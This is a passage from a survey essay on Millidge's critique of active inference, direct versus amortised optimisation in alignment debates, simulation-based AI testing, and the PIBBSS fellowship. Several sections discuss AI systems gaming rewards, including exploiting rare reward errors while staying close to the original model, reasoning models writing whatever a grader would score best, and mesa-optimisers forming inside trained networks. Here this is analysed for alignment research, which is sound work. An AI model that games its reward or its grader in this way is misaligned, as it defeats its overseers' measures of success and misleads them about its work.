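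Which is better depends on whether the 0.3 is how often someone wants the second option or how likely that option is to be the better one. Someone who likes curry on 70 per cent of evenings and pasta on the rest will be happier with the mix. A doctor who is 70 per cent sure that treatment A works better should not give treatment B to 30 per cent of patients, unless she is running a trial.

Millidge and his co-authors trace exploration to the entropy of future observations. This entropy is the sum of the expected information gain about hidden states and the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew those states. An objective that rewards varied observations therefore also rewards information gain, whereas an evidence objective does not.

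But a divergence objective rewards noise as much as information. Suppose one plan opens a box that contains A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and another chooses between A and B by rolling a die weighted with the same probabilities. Opening the box teaches the agent 0.611 units of information about the world, while rolling the die teaches it nothing. Both plans have a divergence of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the box. Expected free energy, where lower is better, is 0 for the box and 0.611 for the die. On this point, the formula Millidge criticised is better than the one he proposed, even though its derivation is weaker.

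In the 2021 paper, Millidge and his co-authors apply the distinction to probability matching, a well-known oddity in human choice. If one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the best strategy is always to choose the first. Many people choose the second about 10 per cent of the time, which reduces their success rate from 90 to 82 per cent. Millidge and his co-authors suggest that such people may be minimising a divergence, and that the habit would help them in a changing world. Minimising a divergence produces the 90/10 split only if people's preferred distribution over the two options is itself 90/10. Converting payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 into preferences with the usual exponential rule gives a split of about 69/31. The researchers call for experiments to find out which kind of objective, if either, people follow.

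Control as inference has an evidence objective, which explains why its exploration is random. Expected free energy fits neither category, and is a bound on each only under certain conditions, such as when the amount the agent has left to learn about the world exceeds the entropy of its observations. As the agent learns more about the world and interprets its observations more accurately, the extra terms shrink towards zero and only the evidence objective remains. A fully informed active inference agent would therefore behave like an ordinary utility maximiser.

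### Later derivations and an engineer's case

Active inference researchers have continued to look for a foundation for expected free energy. Champion and his co-authors collected four common ways of writing it and tried to derive them all from one definition. They examined two candidates for that definition.

The first adds the divergence between predicted and preferred observations to the "ambiguity" of the states the plan leads to, meaning how unpredictable observations are in those states. This is a rearrangement of G. All four versions follow from it, but Champion and colleagues say nobody has yet given a rigorous mathematical justification for it, which agrees with Millidge. It also restricts what an agent can want. In the earlier example of the cup, the palm felt contact at most 90 per cent of the time, so no preferences about holding the cup could correspond to feeling contact 95 per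 cent of the time. The theory would have to exclude a preference for 95 per cent.

The second candidate uses preferences about hidden states instead of observations. It has a justification, but only two of the four versions follow from it, and neither is the one with separate terms for preferences and information gain. Champion and his co-authors note that the literature contains a unified derivation, but only for systems without random fluctuations. Most agents face some randomness, so much of Millidge's objection still stands.

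De Vries's engineering case from March 2026 includes a derivation of planning with expected free energy as a form of variational free energy minimisation. This kind of argument answers Millidge only if the information-gain term follows from the derivation's assumptions and is not itself assumed.

De Vries's main argument, however, is about how to build robots, which have to act before a deadline, on limited power, with data arriving at irregular times. He proposes that they minimise free energy by "reactive message passing", in which many small parts of the model each update when new information reaches them. The robot can interrupt the process at any point and use the best answer so far, so its performance should decline gradually when time or power is short. Perception, learning, planning and control would all use the same procedure, whereas engineers usually build them separately.

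This conflicts with Millidge's practical advice more than with his mathematics. Millidge thinks the best way to do Bayesian inference at present is to represent the probabilities with a neural network and train it by standard methods, because more specialised algorithms do not seem to scale. De Vries replies, in effect, that this has worked for language but much less well for robots. He thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world's best humanoid robots at football. He may be right, but that shows only that robots need a better method, and he presents no benchmark comparisons to show that active inference would be better. Millidge has called attempts to make more principled Bayesian methods competitive commendable and important, so he would presumably welcome an attempt to do this with active inference.

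### Criticism from inside the field

Millidge criticised active inference while still working in the field. He wrote both 2020 papers and the 2021 paper with members of the Sussex group, whom he thanks warmly in his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021).

Millidge also criticised the physics of the free energy principle more than a year before he joined Conjecture, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), written with Miguel Aguilera, Tschantz and Buckley. The paper examines the principle in linear systems, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and identifies an ambiguity in the equations for how a system's most probable state changes over time.

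Supporters of the principle replied in detail. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel said they were "delighted" to comment and accepted that the results were accurate and stood up to rigorous scrutiny. They argued that the critics had misinterpreted how surprise and variational free energy are related, particularly where each reaches its minimum, and that the results did not undermine the principle. A second reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), thanks Aguilera for finding a technical error in an earlier draft and Friston for helpful discussions. This looks like an ordinary scientific disagreement between people on good terms.

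Millidge did change his opinion of the neuroscience. In 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that "considerable empirical evidence" supported active inference. By 2024 he considered the evidence from brains and behaviour quite weak, and preferred to work out the brain's algorithms from experiments before looking for a Bayesian interpretation. He did not point to any experiment that changed his mind. His overall assessment covers the literature only up to about 2021, so it doesn't include the later work by Champion and de Vries.

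### Whether the uses for alignment need active inference

Despite his negative results, Millidge thinks alignment researchers undervalue the Bayesian view of action. He suggests three uses for it, but only in outline.

Millidge starts with uncertainty about goals. Alignment researchers have long worried that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it to an extreme, for example by filling the world with some worthless object. He traces such failures to the AI's overconfidence about its goal. Suppose an AI is 90 per cent confident that it has understood an instruction. A drastic action is worth 10 if it has understood correctly and −1,000 if it hasn't, while a cautious action is worth 5 in either case. An AI that ignores its doubt takes the drastic action, but one that accounts for it calculates an expected value of −91 for that action and chooses the cautious one.

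This calculation is ordinary expected utility with an uncertain utility function. It does not use free energy, and a reinforcement learning agent could do it just as well. It also requires the AI to include the correct interpretation among its hypotheses and give it a reasonable probability. If people's real wishes are not among those hypotheses, the AI can be perfectly calibrated about the others and still do harm.

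Millidge also hopes to limit over-optimisation, in which a system optimises an imperfect measure of success so hard that the measure stops tracking what people wanted. A divergence objective offers a way to do this because it gives the system a distribution to match instead of a quantity to maximise.

Developers already do something similar with language models. They train a model to produce answers that score highly, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and the best possible new model is:

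new(x) ∝ original(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here x is an answer and r(x) is its reward. The formula has the same form as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* argues for this reading. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with a β of 1 the trained model produces the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. With no penalty, it would always produce the first.

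Someone could come up with this method without having heard of active inference, and could use it without the Bayesian interpretation. One commenter on the post expected that any method that raises reward and controls how much the model changes would work in practice, as long as training changes models only a little.

The protection is also limited. With a β of 0.1, the first answer's share rises above 99.99 per cent. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that the reward, the original model and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the distribution the system is trained to match. If that distribution is narrow, even a perfect match produces a narrow range of answers.

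Rare, extreme errors in the reward are a more serious problem. Suppose the original model has a one in a trillion chance of producing an answer whose reward is too high by a billion. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds a million to the expected error but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.02. A system could therefore exploit a mistake in the reward while staying very close to the original model by this measure. Other measures of distance give more weight to such changes, so the choice of divergence matters more here than the choice between active inference and reinforcement learning.

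Finally, Millidge suggests using Bayesian inference to combine many people's preferences. He has in mind proposals to give an AI the values that humanity would arrive at with more knowledge and reflection. He calls the direction promising but doesn't work it out. It would need a model of how people's choices reflect their values, and active inference is only one possible source.

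## How did the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation reach alignment?

The distinction came from variational inference, a family of methods that replace an exact Bayesian answer with the best approximation a computer can find. Direct optimisation searches for the best answer to each new problem. Amortised optimisation uses many solved cases to learn a function that gives answers with little computation. Millidge and the Sussex group used the distinction to classify reinforcement learning algorithms in 2020, and he brought it to alignment researchers about two years later in a post he wrote at Conjecture.

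### Amortised inference before 2020

Amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses. A café that pays £3,000 for a coffee machine and sells 30,000 cups has spent ten pence a cup on the machine. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human thinking. They pointed out that most inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. They suspected that people reuse their earlier conclusions.

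To test this, they told 146 participants that an enemy was bribing officers in a small military hierarchy. An officer had a 70 per cent chance of defecting if his superior had defected, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. Some participants judged a middle-ranking officer first and then the general, a harder question that includes the easier one. Others answered in the reverse order. Participants' answers to the two questions were weakly correlated (0.28) when the easier one came first, and not significantly correlated when it came second. In a second experiment, people who could reuse an answer also answered the harder question faster.

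These participants were reusing stored answers. Machine-learning researchers go further and train a neural network to answer questions directly, including new ones. A well-known example is the variational autoencoder, a program that learns to compress and regenerate data such as images. Its encoder network turns an image into an approximate belief about the image's hidden causes in a single pass. Without the encoder, the program would have to adjust that belief step by step for every image.

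Amortisation loses some accuracy. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) uses the term "amortization gap" for how far the network's estimate falls short of the one full optimisation would reach. Suppose a builder wants to know how many one-metre tiles will cover a square floor. The direct method is to try different numbers until the tiles fit exactly. An amortised method is to plot the number of tiles against the width for three floors he has already tiled, draw the best straight line through the points, and read the answer off the line. That answer will usually be wrong, because the number of tiles grows with the square of the width.

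| Side of the floor | Tiles needed | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 m | 4 | 4.7 |
| 3 m | 9 | 8.7 |
| 10 m | 100 | 36.7 |

The line is slightly wrong even for the three floors the builder used to draw it, because a single straight line has to fit all three. For a much larger floor, it is far off. A curve with a squared term would have been right for all four floors, so an amortised method's success on unfamiliar cases depends heavily on what kind of function it learns.

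Researchers soon reduced the gap by combining the two methods. Marino and his co-authors trained a network to improve its own estimate over several steps. The review *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) describes a 2018 method by Kim and colleagues, in which a network makes the first guess and ordinary optimisation refines it.

The phrase "amortised optimisation" also predates Millidge's post. It was the title of a 2017 blog post, *amortized optimization*, whose writer had used it often with friends over the summer. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers uses from control to optimal transport, and reports that amortised methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than traditional ones.

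### Planning and habit in the 2020 papers

In control as inference, an agent can choose its actions by either method. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, set out the two objectives side by side. In simplified notation:

Iterative: for the current situation s, find the θ that maximises L(θ, s)

Amortised: find the φ that maximises the average of L(f_φ(s), s) over all recorded situations

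L is the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping actions varied. The parameters θ describe what to do in one situation, so an agent using the first objective must find a new θ for each new situation. In the second objective, φ are the weights of a network f that turns any situation into a θ. The agent finds φ during training and afterwards only has to run the network. Millidge later renamed the iterative method "direct".

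Millidge and colleagues combined this distinction with another, between a plan, which is a whole sequence of actions, and a policy, which gives one action at a time. Most existing algorithms fell into place:

| | Computed for each situation | Learned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Planning algorithms | Almost unexplored |
| Policy | Some methods from control theory | Standard model-free reinforcement learning |

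Model-free methods learn from experience which actions lead to reward, whereas model-based methods use a model of the world to predict the consequences of actions. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge wrote that this older division matches the amortised and iterative categories fairly cleanly but not perfectly. The nearly empty box suggested trying an algorithm that learns to produce whole plans. Such a plan resembles what biologists call a fixed action pattern, a sequence of movements that an animal runs through as a unit.

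Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, built an agent that uses both direct and amortised optimisation. Its trained policy proposes an action, a learned model predicts the resulting state, and the policy proposes the next action from that state, until the agent has a rough plan. A planner then refines the plan over several rounds, giving more weight to action sequences with higher predicted reward. The agent carries out only the first action, then plans again.

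As the agent learns, it relies less on the planner and more on the policy. In a simple test, the agent had to steer a point through a small hole in a wall. At first the policy's proposals were so uncertain that the planner determined the actions almost alone, but by the end the planner barely changed them. On a harder task with a simulated running robot, the hybrid learned faster and finished better than either the policy or a planner alone. The researchers acknowledged that their planner did worse than in earlier publications, probably because they had given it fewer parameters, so the comparison may overstate the hybrid's advantage.

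*Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022) applied the same design to perception. A network makes a quick guess about an image, and predictive coding corrects it. After enough training on handwritten digits, the guess was accurate without correction.

None of this requires expected free energy. Tschantz and colleagues cite Friston's work on planning only as one of several examples of iterative inference. So Millidge later brought to alignment a way of thinking about action as inference that active inference shares with much of machine learning.

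### The post written at Conjecture

Millidge published *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* on the forum between joining Conjecture in September 2022 and 3 January 2023, when another post linked to it. He wanted to clear up arguments about whether reinforcement learning agents try to get reward, and whether models that generate text are likely to become agents.

His main example of direct optimisation is a program that plays a board game by searching a tree of possible moves. In chess, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves by each player means considering about 1.5 million sequences. The program builds this tree when it has to move and discards it afterwards. It needs only the rules and enough computing power. An amortised chess player would study millions of games and learn to go from a position to a good move without searching.

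The post gives the direct objective as:

θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ;x) || p(x,θ)]

"Argmin" means "the value that makes this smallest", x is the data, and q is the belief to adjust. The formula confused a reader from alignment, who objected in a comment that it compares a belief about θ with a joint distribution over θ and x, and suggested p(θ|x) instead. Both versions lead to the same belief, because they differ only by the surprise, which q does not affect. Millidge had written down variational free energy, in a shorthand that he and his colleagues had also used in 2020. This is perhaps the clearest trace of his old field in the post.

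For amortised optimisation, he assumes a dataset D that pairs each problem x with its solution θ*. With the symbols tidied as the same commenter proposed, the objective is:

φ* = argmin_φ E_D[loss(θ*, f_φ(x))]

The network f learns to reproduce the solutions, and the loss measures its errors. This version is narrower than the 2020 one, which scored the network's own proposals and did not need correct answers. Millidge mentions that reinforcement learning must work without correct answers, but several of his conclusions fit the narrower version better.

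The methods also differ in what they would achieve with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best possible solution, while an amortised optimiser would arrive at the correct Bayesian probabilities for solutions, given its data. Suppose 60 per cent of the players in a collection of amateur games fell for a certain trap. With more computing power, an amortised model of those games would get closer to giving the losing move a probability of 60 per cent, whereas a perfect search would avoid the trap.

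### The claims about alignment

Millidge argues that classical alignment arguments, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky's, assume a direct optimiser of unlimited power. Their standard model is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Such an agent can behave in ways completely unlike anything it has done before. People can control only its reward function, so any mistake in that function could be disastrous.

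He thinks shard theory, the view that trained agents act on learned habits of valuing, describes amortised optimisers. Reward shapes an agent's habits during training, but in a new situation the agent extends those habits rather than calculating how to get more reward. A direct optimiser does aim at reward, so on his view the two camps were partly talking about different kinds of system.

In the post, Millidge is fairly optimistic about amortised systems. If dangerous behaviour is very improbable given the training data, a better model of that data should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that the model generalises badly. Developers can choose the data as well as the reward. Millidge expected capabilities to grow smoothly, with diminishing returns to extra data and computing power, and hoped developers might give such a system a rough sense of human values, like the one people have.

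But he thought artificial general intelligence would most likely combine direct and amortised optimisation, relying mostly on amortisation, though he called himself "highly uncertain". AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combines them by using learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a tree search to choose a move. People also combine them, acting mostly on habit and planning when a task is new and important.

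### Who took it up

The forum lists 23 links to the post up to March 2025. Ten are from comments, and the other thirteen are from nine posts, four of which appear on two forums. At least one of the nine is by Millidge himself, a 2025 post on recursive self-improvement. Ten of the 23 links date from April 2023. The post therefore received a burst of attention and then occasional use over two years, in a fairly small circle, although the list would not include anyone who used the terms without linking to the post.

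The burst had much to do with the forum writer DragonGod, who published a summary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, that April. DragonGod called Millidge's the most important blog post they had read that year, and planned a series on its implications. They also suggested treating direct and amortised optimisation as the ends of a spectrum, since people and other sophisticated systems fall in between.

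An October 2024 essay on wisdom extended the idea much further, arguing that a wise person is good at reusing the results of past optimisation, including other people's. One example is a traditional 14-step method of making arrows, which no single person worked out. In this broader sense, evolution and culture can amortise too, so amortisation no longer needs a neural network or even a learner. The essay also warned that an amortised process can create a direct optimiser, as evolution did when it produced humans.

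One commenter on Millidge's post connected it with active inference, where some researchers contrast planning with "deontic" action, which means doing what a typical person would do in the same situation. An example is stopping at a red light at four in the morning when nobody is around. The comment drew no visible discussion, though it could have led alignment researchers back to the active inference literature.

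Millidge later stressed the danger of hybrids more. In a forum comment in March 2024, he wrote that AI would eventually develop towards systems like AlphaGo, and that most of the danger lay in those systems rather than in larger generative models. Another commenter replied that direct optimisation had not worked at scale, and that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero still played extremely well with its search switched off.

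### Objections from the comments

A reader of DragonGod's summary thought a direct optimiser sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. The ideas overlap, but "direct" describes only how a system finds its answers, while "mesa-optimiser" also describes where the system came from. A chess program that someone wrote by hand is a direct optimiser but not a mesa-optimiser, because nobody trained it. Using Millidge's terms, one can ask when amortised training will produce a direct optimiser inside the network.

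He leaves the question of whether amortised systems might contain direct optimisers to a postscript. There he suggests that search would be hard to fit inside a language model, because the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers and cannot loop. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that the space of possible networks is large. Another complained that he treats amortised systems as safer in the main text before admitting in the postscript that they might contain direct optimisers. This criticism seems right, because his reassuring claims hold only if amortised systems don't contain direct optimisers.

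The same commenter denied that modelling a distribution makes a system any more benign, because almost any task can be described that way. For instance, one could train a model to imitate a dataset showing how a superintelligence would solve alignment. Another reader answered that the distinction still rules out a text predictor producing solutions that its data do not contain. Both have a point. A distribution can consist of a powerful optimiser's decisions, and a network that imitated them perfectly would be as dangerous as the optimiser. In practice, though, it matters a great deal whether the data come from people's writing or from a search for high reward.

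Another commenter raised this difficulty for reinforcement learning. Millidge's limiting case assumes a fixed dataset, but developers with more computing power can let an agent gather more experience. An agent that explored everything would eventually find the same solutions as a direct optimiser, including the unwanted ones, and would learn to repeat them. Removing the unwanted solutions from the data might be as hard as keeping a direct optimiser away from them.

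One comment proposed comparing two ways to use a reward model, which is a network that scores answers. A developer can train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is amortised optimisation, or leave the language model unchanged, generate perhaps 50 answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation. According to the commenter, research has found that over-optimisation of the score follows a different mathematical pattern in each method. This supports Millidge's view that the methods have different safety properties, at least on familiar kinds of input. The comment does not establish whether the difference holds on unfamiliar ones, where he most needs it to.

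### Models that reason before answering

In 2025 and 2026, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering. Typically, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the results, and training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. By Millidge's definitions, this training is amortised because it uses reward only to adjust the network's weights.

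Answering a question is harder to classify as direct or amortised, because the model may try an approach in writing, find a mistake and start again. Each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it can loop even though each pass through the network has a fixed length. In a footnote to the post, Millidge described step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of direct optimisation. In the postscript, he warned that a mesa-optimiser could form across several passes, especially if the model had a scratchpad. He thought this would probably be difficult in ordinary text prediction, but reasoning models have a scratchpad and are rewarded for using it well.

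His forecast of a mainly amortised hybrid has therefore held up well, although these hybrids differ from AlphaGo. AlphaGo's programmers wrote its search procedure, so they knew what it was maximising. In a reasoning model, one network generates the steps, evaluates them and determines when to stop. The written reasoning may look like a search, but a learned habit of checking work would look similar, and researchers cannot tell which it is from behaviour alone.

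Machine-learning theory has also blurred the boundary between direct and amortised optimisation. *Iterative Amortized Inference*, a 2025 paper that shares its main title with the work of Marino and colleagues, treats a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt as a kind of amortisation. It proposes models that refine their solutions step by step over small batches of data. Because the refinement is both iterative and learned, DragonGod's spectrum fits such systems better than two separate categories.

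The post's reassurances have held up less well than its forecast. Millidge expected an amortised system's behaviour to stay close to its training data, but a model that learns from its own attempts keeps changing that data. Longer reasoning can also take the model further from anything it has produced before. The claim that trained agents do not aim at reward also looks weaker now. A reasoning model could work out how a grader would mark its answer and write whatever would score best, which would be direct optimisation of reward by a system with amortised training. Reward hacking alone does not prove that this is happening, because a model can also repeat a trick that was rewarded in training.

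### Open problems and the textbook from 2100

Millidge's boldest claim in the post is that nobody could get the solution to alignment, even in theory, by asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that contains it, as some people had suggested. The model learns which texts are probable given its data, and no such textbook is among them. The data do contain people's guesses about the solution, so a better model would produce more convincing guesses. It could give the true solution only by generalising wrongly, and should do so less often as it improved. Millidge allows that a model might briefly be capable enough to find the solution but not yet accurate enough to imitate people's ignorance of it.

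Open problems in mathematics are a natural test, since a model cannot copy a solution that nobody has written. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, discussed solved open problems in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). FrontierMath Erdős is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left behind hundreds of unsolved questions.

If a system built on a language model has solved one of these problems, such systems can produce solutions that were not in their training data. That would refute Millidge's claim if it applied to all such systems, but he was writing about a model that only predicts text. A system that has learned from reward, tries many approaches and rejects those that fail is a hybrid, and he expected hybrids to find new solutions, as tree search does in Go.

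This defence could become too easy, since one could call any system a hybrid after it succeeds. A fairer test would take a model trained only to predict text and give it problems that mathematicians solved after its training data ended, with no written reasoning, repeated attempts or outside checks. Testers would also have to search the older literature, because a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. If the model regularly solved such problems, that would count against even the narrow form of Millidge's claim.

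We already have some reason to doubt the narrow claim. The builder with the straight line could not tile a ten-metre floor, but a builder who found the rule behind the same three examples could. Similarly, a predictor may learn rules of reasoning from mathematical texts and apply them to a problem that none of the texts solve. If the people it imitates would have failed at that problem, Millidge would call the model's success a fault. However, a prompt that opens with a correct statement and half of a valid proof makes a correct ending more probable.

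In any case, we could infer little about the textbook from success in mathematics. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a finished proof, which gives both training and search a reliable target. Nobody has a comparable test for a solution to alignment, and a hybrid that optimised for human readers' approval might only make its guess more persuasive.

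## Who else changed field, and by what routes?

Besides Millidge, two researchers have records clear enough to follow, Manuel Baltieri and Fernando Rosas. Unlike Millidge, neither took a job in alignment. Baltieri trained in active inference for longer than Millidge, then moved to industrial machine learning and later to mathematical theories of agents. Rosas came from a neighbouring part of neuroscience and kept his university posts while also receiving AI safety funding. The PIBBSS fellowship has drawn several dozen more people towards alignment since 2022, but its published reports do not identify any of them as active inference researchers.

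### Manuel Baltieri

According to his CV, Baltieri took a first degree at Trento in 2012, with a dissertation on choosing investment portfolios. He then did a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems at Sussex. In his 2014 dissertation there, he used the free energy principle to make an agent follow a path through a one-dimensional world. He spent most of 2015 as Christopher Buckley's research assistant, building active inference models, and stayed to do a doctorate under Buckley and Thomas Nowotny.

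In his 2019 thesis, he presents active inference as a bridge between control theory and embodied cognitive science, which studies how thinking depends on having a body. Several of his papers from those years concern PID controllers, the feedback devices that hold an oven at a set temperature or a car at a set speed. Baltieri and Buckley described such a controller as an active inference agent with a very simple generative model.

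Baltieri spent eight months as a postdoc at Sussex, where he tried control as inference and active inference on robots. He then went to the RIKEN research institute in Japan for two years to model brains. In the autumn of 2021 he also wrote code for Nested Minds, a company applying active inference to fields including robotics and finance.

In November 2021 Baltieri joined Araya, a company in Tokyo, where he first worked on program synthesis (getting a computer to write programs) and on fine-tuning, prompting and evaluating large language models. In October 2022 he became chief researcher and went back to theory. Since then he has worked on mathematical descriptions of how agents interact with their environments, using string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes and wires with exact rules for combining them. His social media profile still listed him as chief researcher in November 2025.

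Baltieri stopped working mainly on active inference, but neither of these jobs was in alignment, so he did not change field in the sense used here. His CV gives no reason for the shift. He did take an interest in alignment, and in 2023 he spoke at an alignment conference in Tokyo and at two meetings in Oxford, one of them called "Active Inference meets AI Alignment". At that meeting he compared the free energy principle with the internal model principle, a result in control theory about when a controller must contain a model of the disturbances it corrects.

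Baltieri's research questions have stayed fairly similar as he has changed employers. In his research statement, he asks whether there is a sharp distinction between cognitive and non-cognitive systems, and what part observers play in deciding that something is an agent. He was already asking this in 2020, when he gave an active inference account of the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine. The governor can be described as making predictions, but the paper's title places those predictions "in the eye of the beholder". Alignment researchers face much the same problem when they ask whether a language model has goals or whether people just find it convenient to describe its behavior that way.

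### Simplifying the world an AI is tested in

Baltieri's most substantial work on AI safety is a paper about testing AI agents in simulated worlds before letting them act in the real one. An accurate simulation can take so much computing power that developers can't run many tests. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far one can simplify the simulation without changing anything the agent could notice, however capable it is.

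The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat. A computer reads the brain's outgoing signals and sends back plausible sensations, so the brain can't tell that it has no body. An AI agent is in a similar position, because it interacts with the world only through the actions it takes and the outcomes it receives. Rosas and his co-authors use the term "interface" for the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. If two simulations have the same interface, no agent can tell them apart, so the tester can use whichever is more convenient.

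This part of the paper is closest to active inference, in which an agent also has to work out hidden causes from its own sensations and actions. Rosas and colleagues cite active inference models by Baltieri, Buckley and Tschantz when they introduce the interface, and they open the discussion with a line from Helmholtz. But in their paper the model belongs to whoever is testing the agent, rather than to the agent as in active inference.

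They represent the simulated world as a transducer, a machine with a set of memory states. Given a state s and an action a, it produces an outcome y and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(y, s′ | a, s). One way to shrink it is to merge states that behave identically. If a simulated kettle can be red or blue but the robot under test can't detect colour, the tester can merge the red and blue versions of every state without changing the interface.

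Merging often stops short of the smallest possible model. Suppose an agent can flip either of two switches, and can look at one of them, but looking makes both spring back down. The switches have four possible states. No two of these behave identically, so the tester can't merge any. But the agent never sees both switches at once, and this makes one of the states redundant. The chance of any observation when both switches are up equals:

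(chance if only the first is up) + (chance if only the second is up) − (chance if both are down)

A model could therefore drop the "both up" state and represent it by giving the other three states weights of 1, 1 and −1. These add up to one, as probabilities should, and the model predicts every observation correctly. But nobody can simulate a situation that occurs with probability −1, so the tester can no longer watch the world move from state to state. Rosas and colleagues prove that negative weights can always shrink a model with this kind of redundancy. The most compact model may then be impossible to interpret, and this trade-off between efficiency and interpretability is the paper's main result.

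A tester might also want to know what an agent could learn inside the simulation. An ideal agent would hold a belief b(s) about the current state and update it after each action and outcome:

b_new(s′) = (1/Z) Σ_s p(y, s′ | a, s) b(s)

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result is the exact Bayesian answer that active inference approximates. Rosas and colleagues prove that even if agents start from different ideas about the hidden world, any model they could compute from their past reduces to the same smallest model once identical states are merged. This smallest model treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. With the switches, it would record which ones are up but not how many times the agent had flipped them.

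This result gives interpretability researchers something specific to look for in a network that predicts well. Rosas and colleagues connect it to earlier research that found a geometric pattern of beliefs in the residual streams of transformers.

When a test ends badly, the tester may want to run the simulation backwards to see where things went wrong. This works only if the latest action and the resulting state reveal as much about the previous state as the agent's full history of actions would. The switches fail this condition because they are always down after the agent looks, so the tester would need to know about earlier flips to tell where they had been. Even when the condition fails, the tester can use the full record of actions and outcomes to work out which earlier states were likely and find "danger zones" that tend to lead to trouble.

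The paper keeps active inference's view of an agent's position in the world but not its theory of how agents choose, so it uses neither expected free energy nor preferences. Most of the mathematics comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much a system must remember to produce a given pattern of behaviour. This is an advantage for testing AI, because the results apply to any agent, including those that don't resemble active inference agents.

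The results are theoretical, though, and they assume that the simplified world must reproduce the original interface perfectly. If a detailed simulation differs from reality in a way that an AI can detect, even a perfectly simplified version will differ in the same way.

### Fernando Rosas

Rosas stayed in neuroscience. On the 2025 paper he lists posts in informatics and consciousness science at Sussex, in brain sciences at Imperial College London and at an Oxford centre for the study of human flourishing. He also lists PIBBSS, an organisation that brings people who study natural intelligence into AI safety. It supported him through its programme for research affiliates. ARIA, a British government research agency, funded him and Boyd through its Safeguarded AI programme, and a Japanese research programme funded Baltieri.

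It is less clear how much active inference research Rosas has done. He works near people who know the field well: Anil Seth directs the Sussex consciousness centre, and the paper's acknowledgements list both Seth and Buckley for their comments. But the two earlier works of his that he cites are on information theory and the statistics of neural networks, and the active inference research in the reference list is by other people. On this evidence, he works near the field rather than in it, so his case can't show where training in active inference leads.

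It does show contact between communities. Rosas and his co-authors thank Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and, unusually for an academic paper, cite one of her Alignment Forum posts for a mathematical construction, a version of grouping histories by what they predict.

### The PIBBSS fellowship

Since 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has run a fellowship of about three months that pairs researchers from other disciplines with mentors in alignment. According to its retrospective on the first year, PIBBSS wanted insights from the fellows' disciplines to reach their mentors and the wider alignment community. It also hoped to recruit talented people, connect fields, and find out whether this kind of research was worth supporting.

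PIBBSS received 121 applications for its first cohort and accepted 20 fellows, about one in six, who worked with 14 mentors. Only four of the 20 had previously been involved in technical discussions of AI risk. Ten had heard of the subject but not gone into it, and six knew almost nothing about it. All 20 joined a six-week reading group before they started. The fellowship therefore gave newcomers a way into the field, though places were hard to get.

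Nora and Dusan organised the second year and describe it in *Retrospective* (2024). That year had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and everyone spent the second half of the programme together in Prague. The fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than those of 2022, and most had or were finishing a doctorate.

PIBBSS fellows got $3,000 a month in 2022. The call for the next cohort (PIBBSS, 2026) offers the same amount, plus accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. About 20 fellows are due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Philanthropy provides at least part of the funding. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants totalling $1,686,290, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which had also supported the programme in 2023.

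### What the fellowship achieved

The organisers judged that between six and ten of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research. They thought the programme had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, mostly people who had known little about alignment. Some changed their research or took new jobs, but the retrospective gives no number. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

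These are the organisers' own judgements, made within about a year, and PIBBSS was applying for money to run the programme again. But it was fairly frank about what had gone wrong. Fellows had published too little during the summer, partly because academics prefer to wait until they have a proper paper. Transferring ideas from other disciplines to the alignment of current machine-learning systems had also been much harder than expected.

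PIBBSS found that fellows working on basic questions about agents and minds could often use the concepts they already had, because philosophers and cognitive scientists were asking similar questions. Fellows working on machine-learning systems had to invent much of the vocabulary they needed to connect, for example, evolutionary theory with how a neural network is trained. Those who succeeded tended to already know some machine learning.

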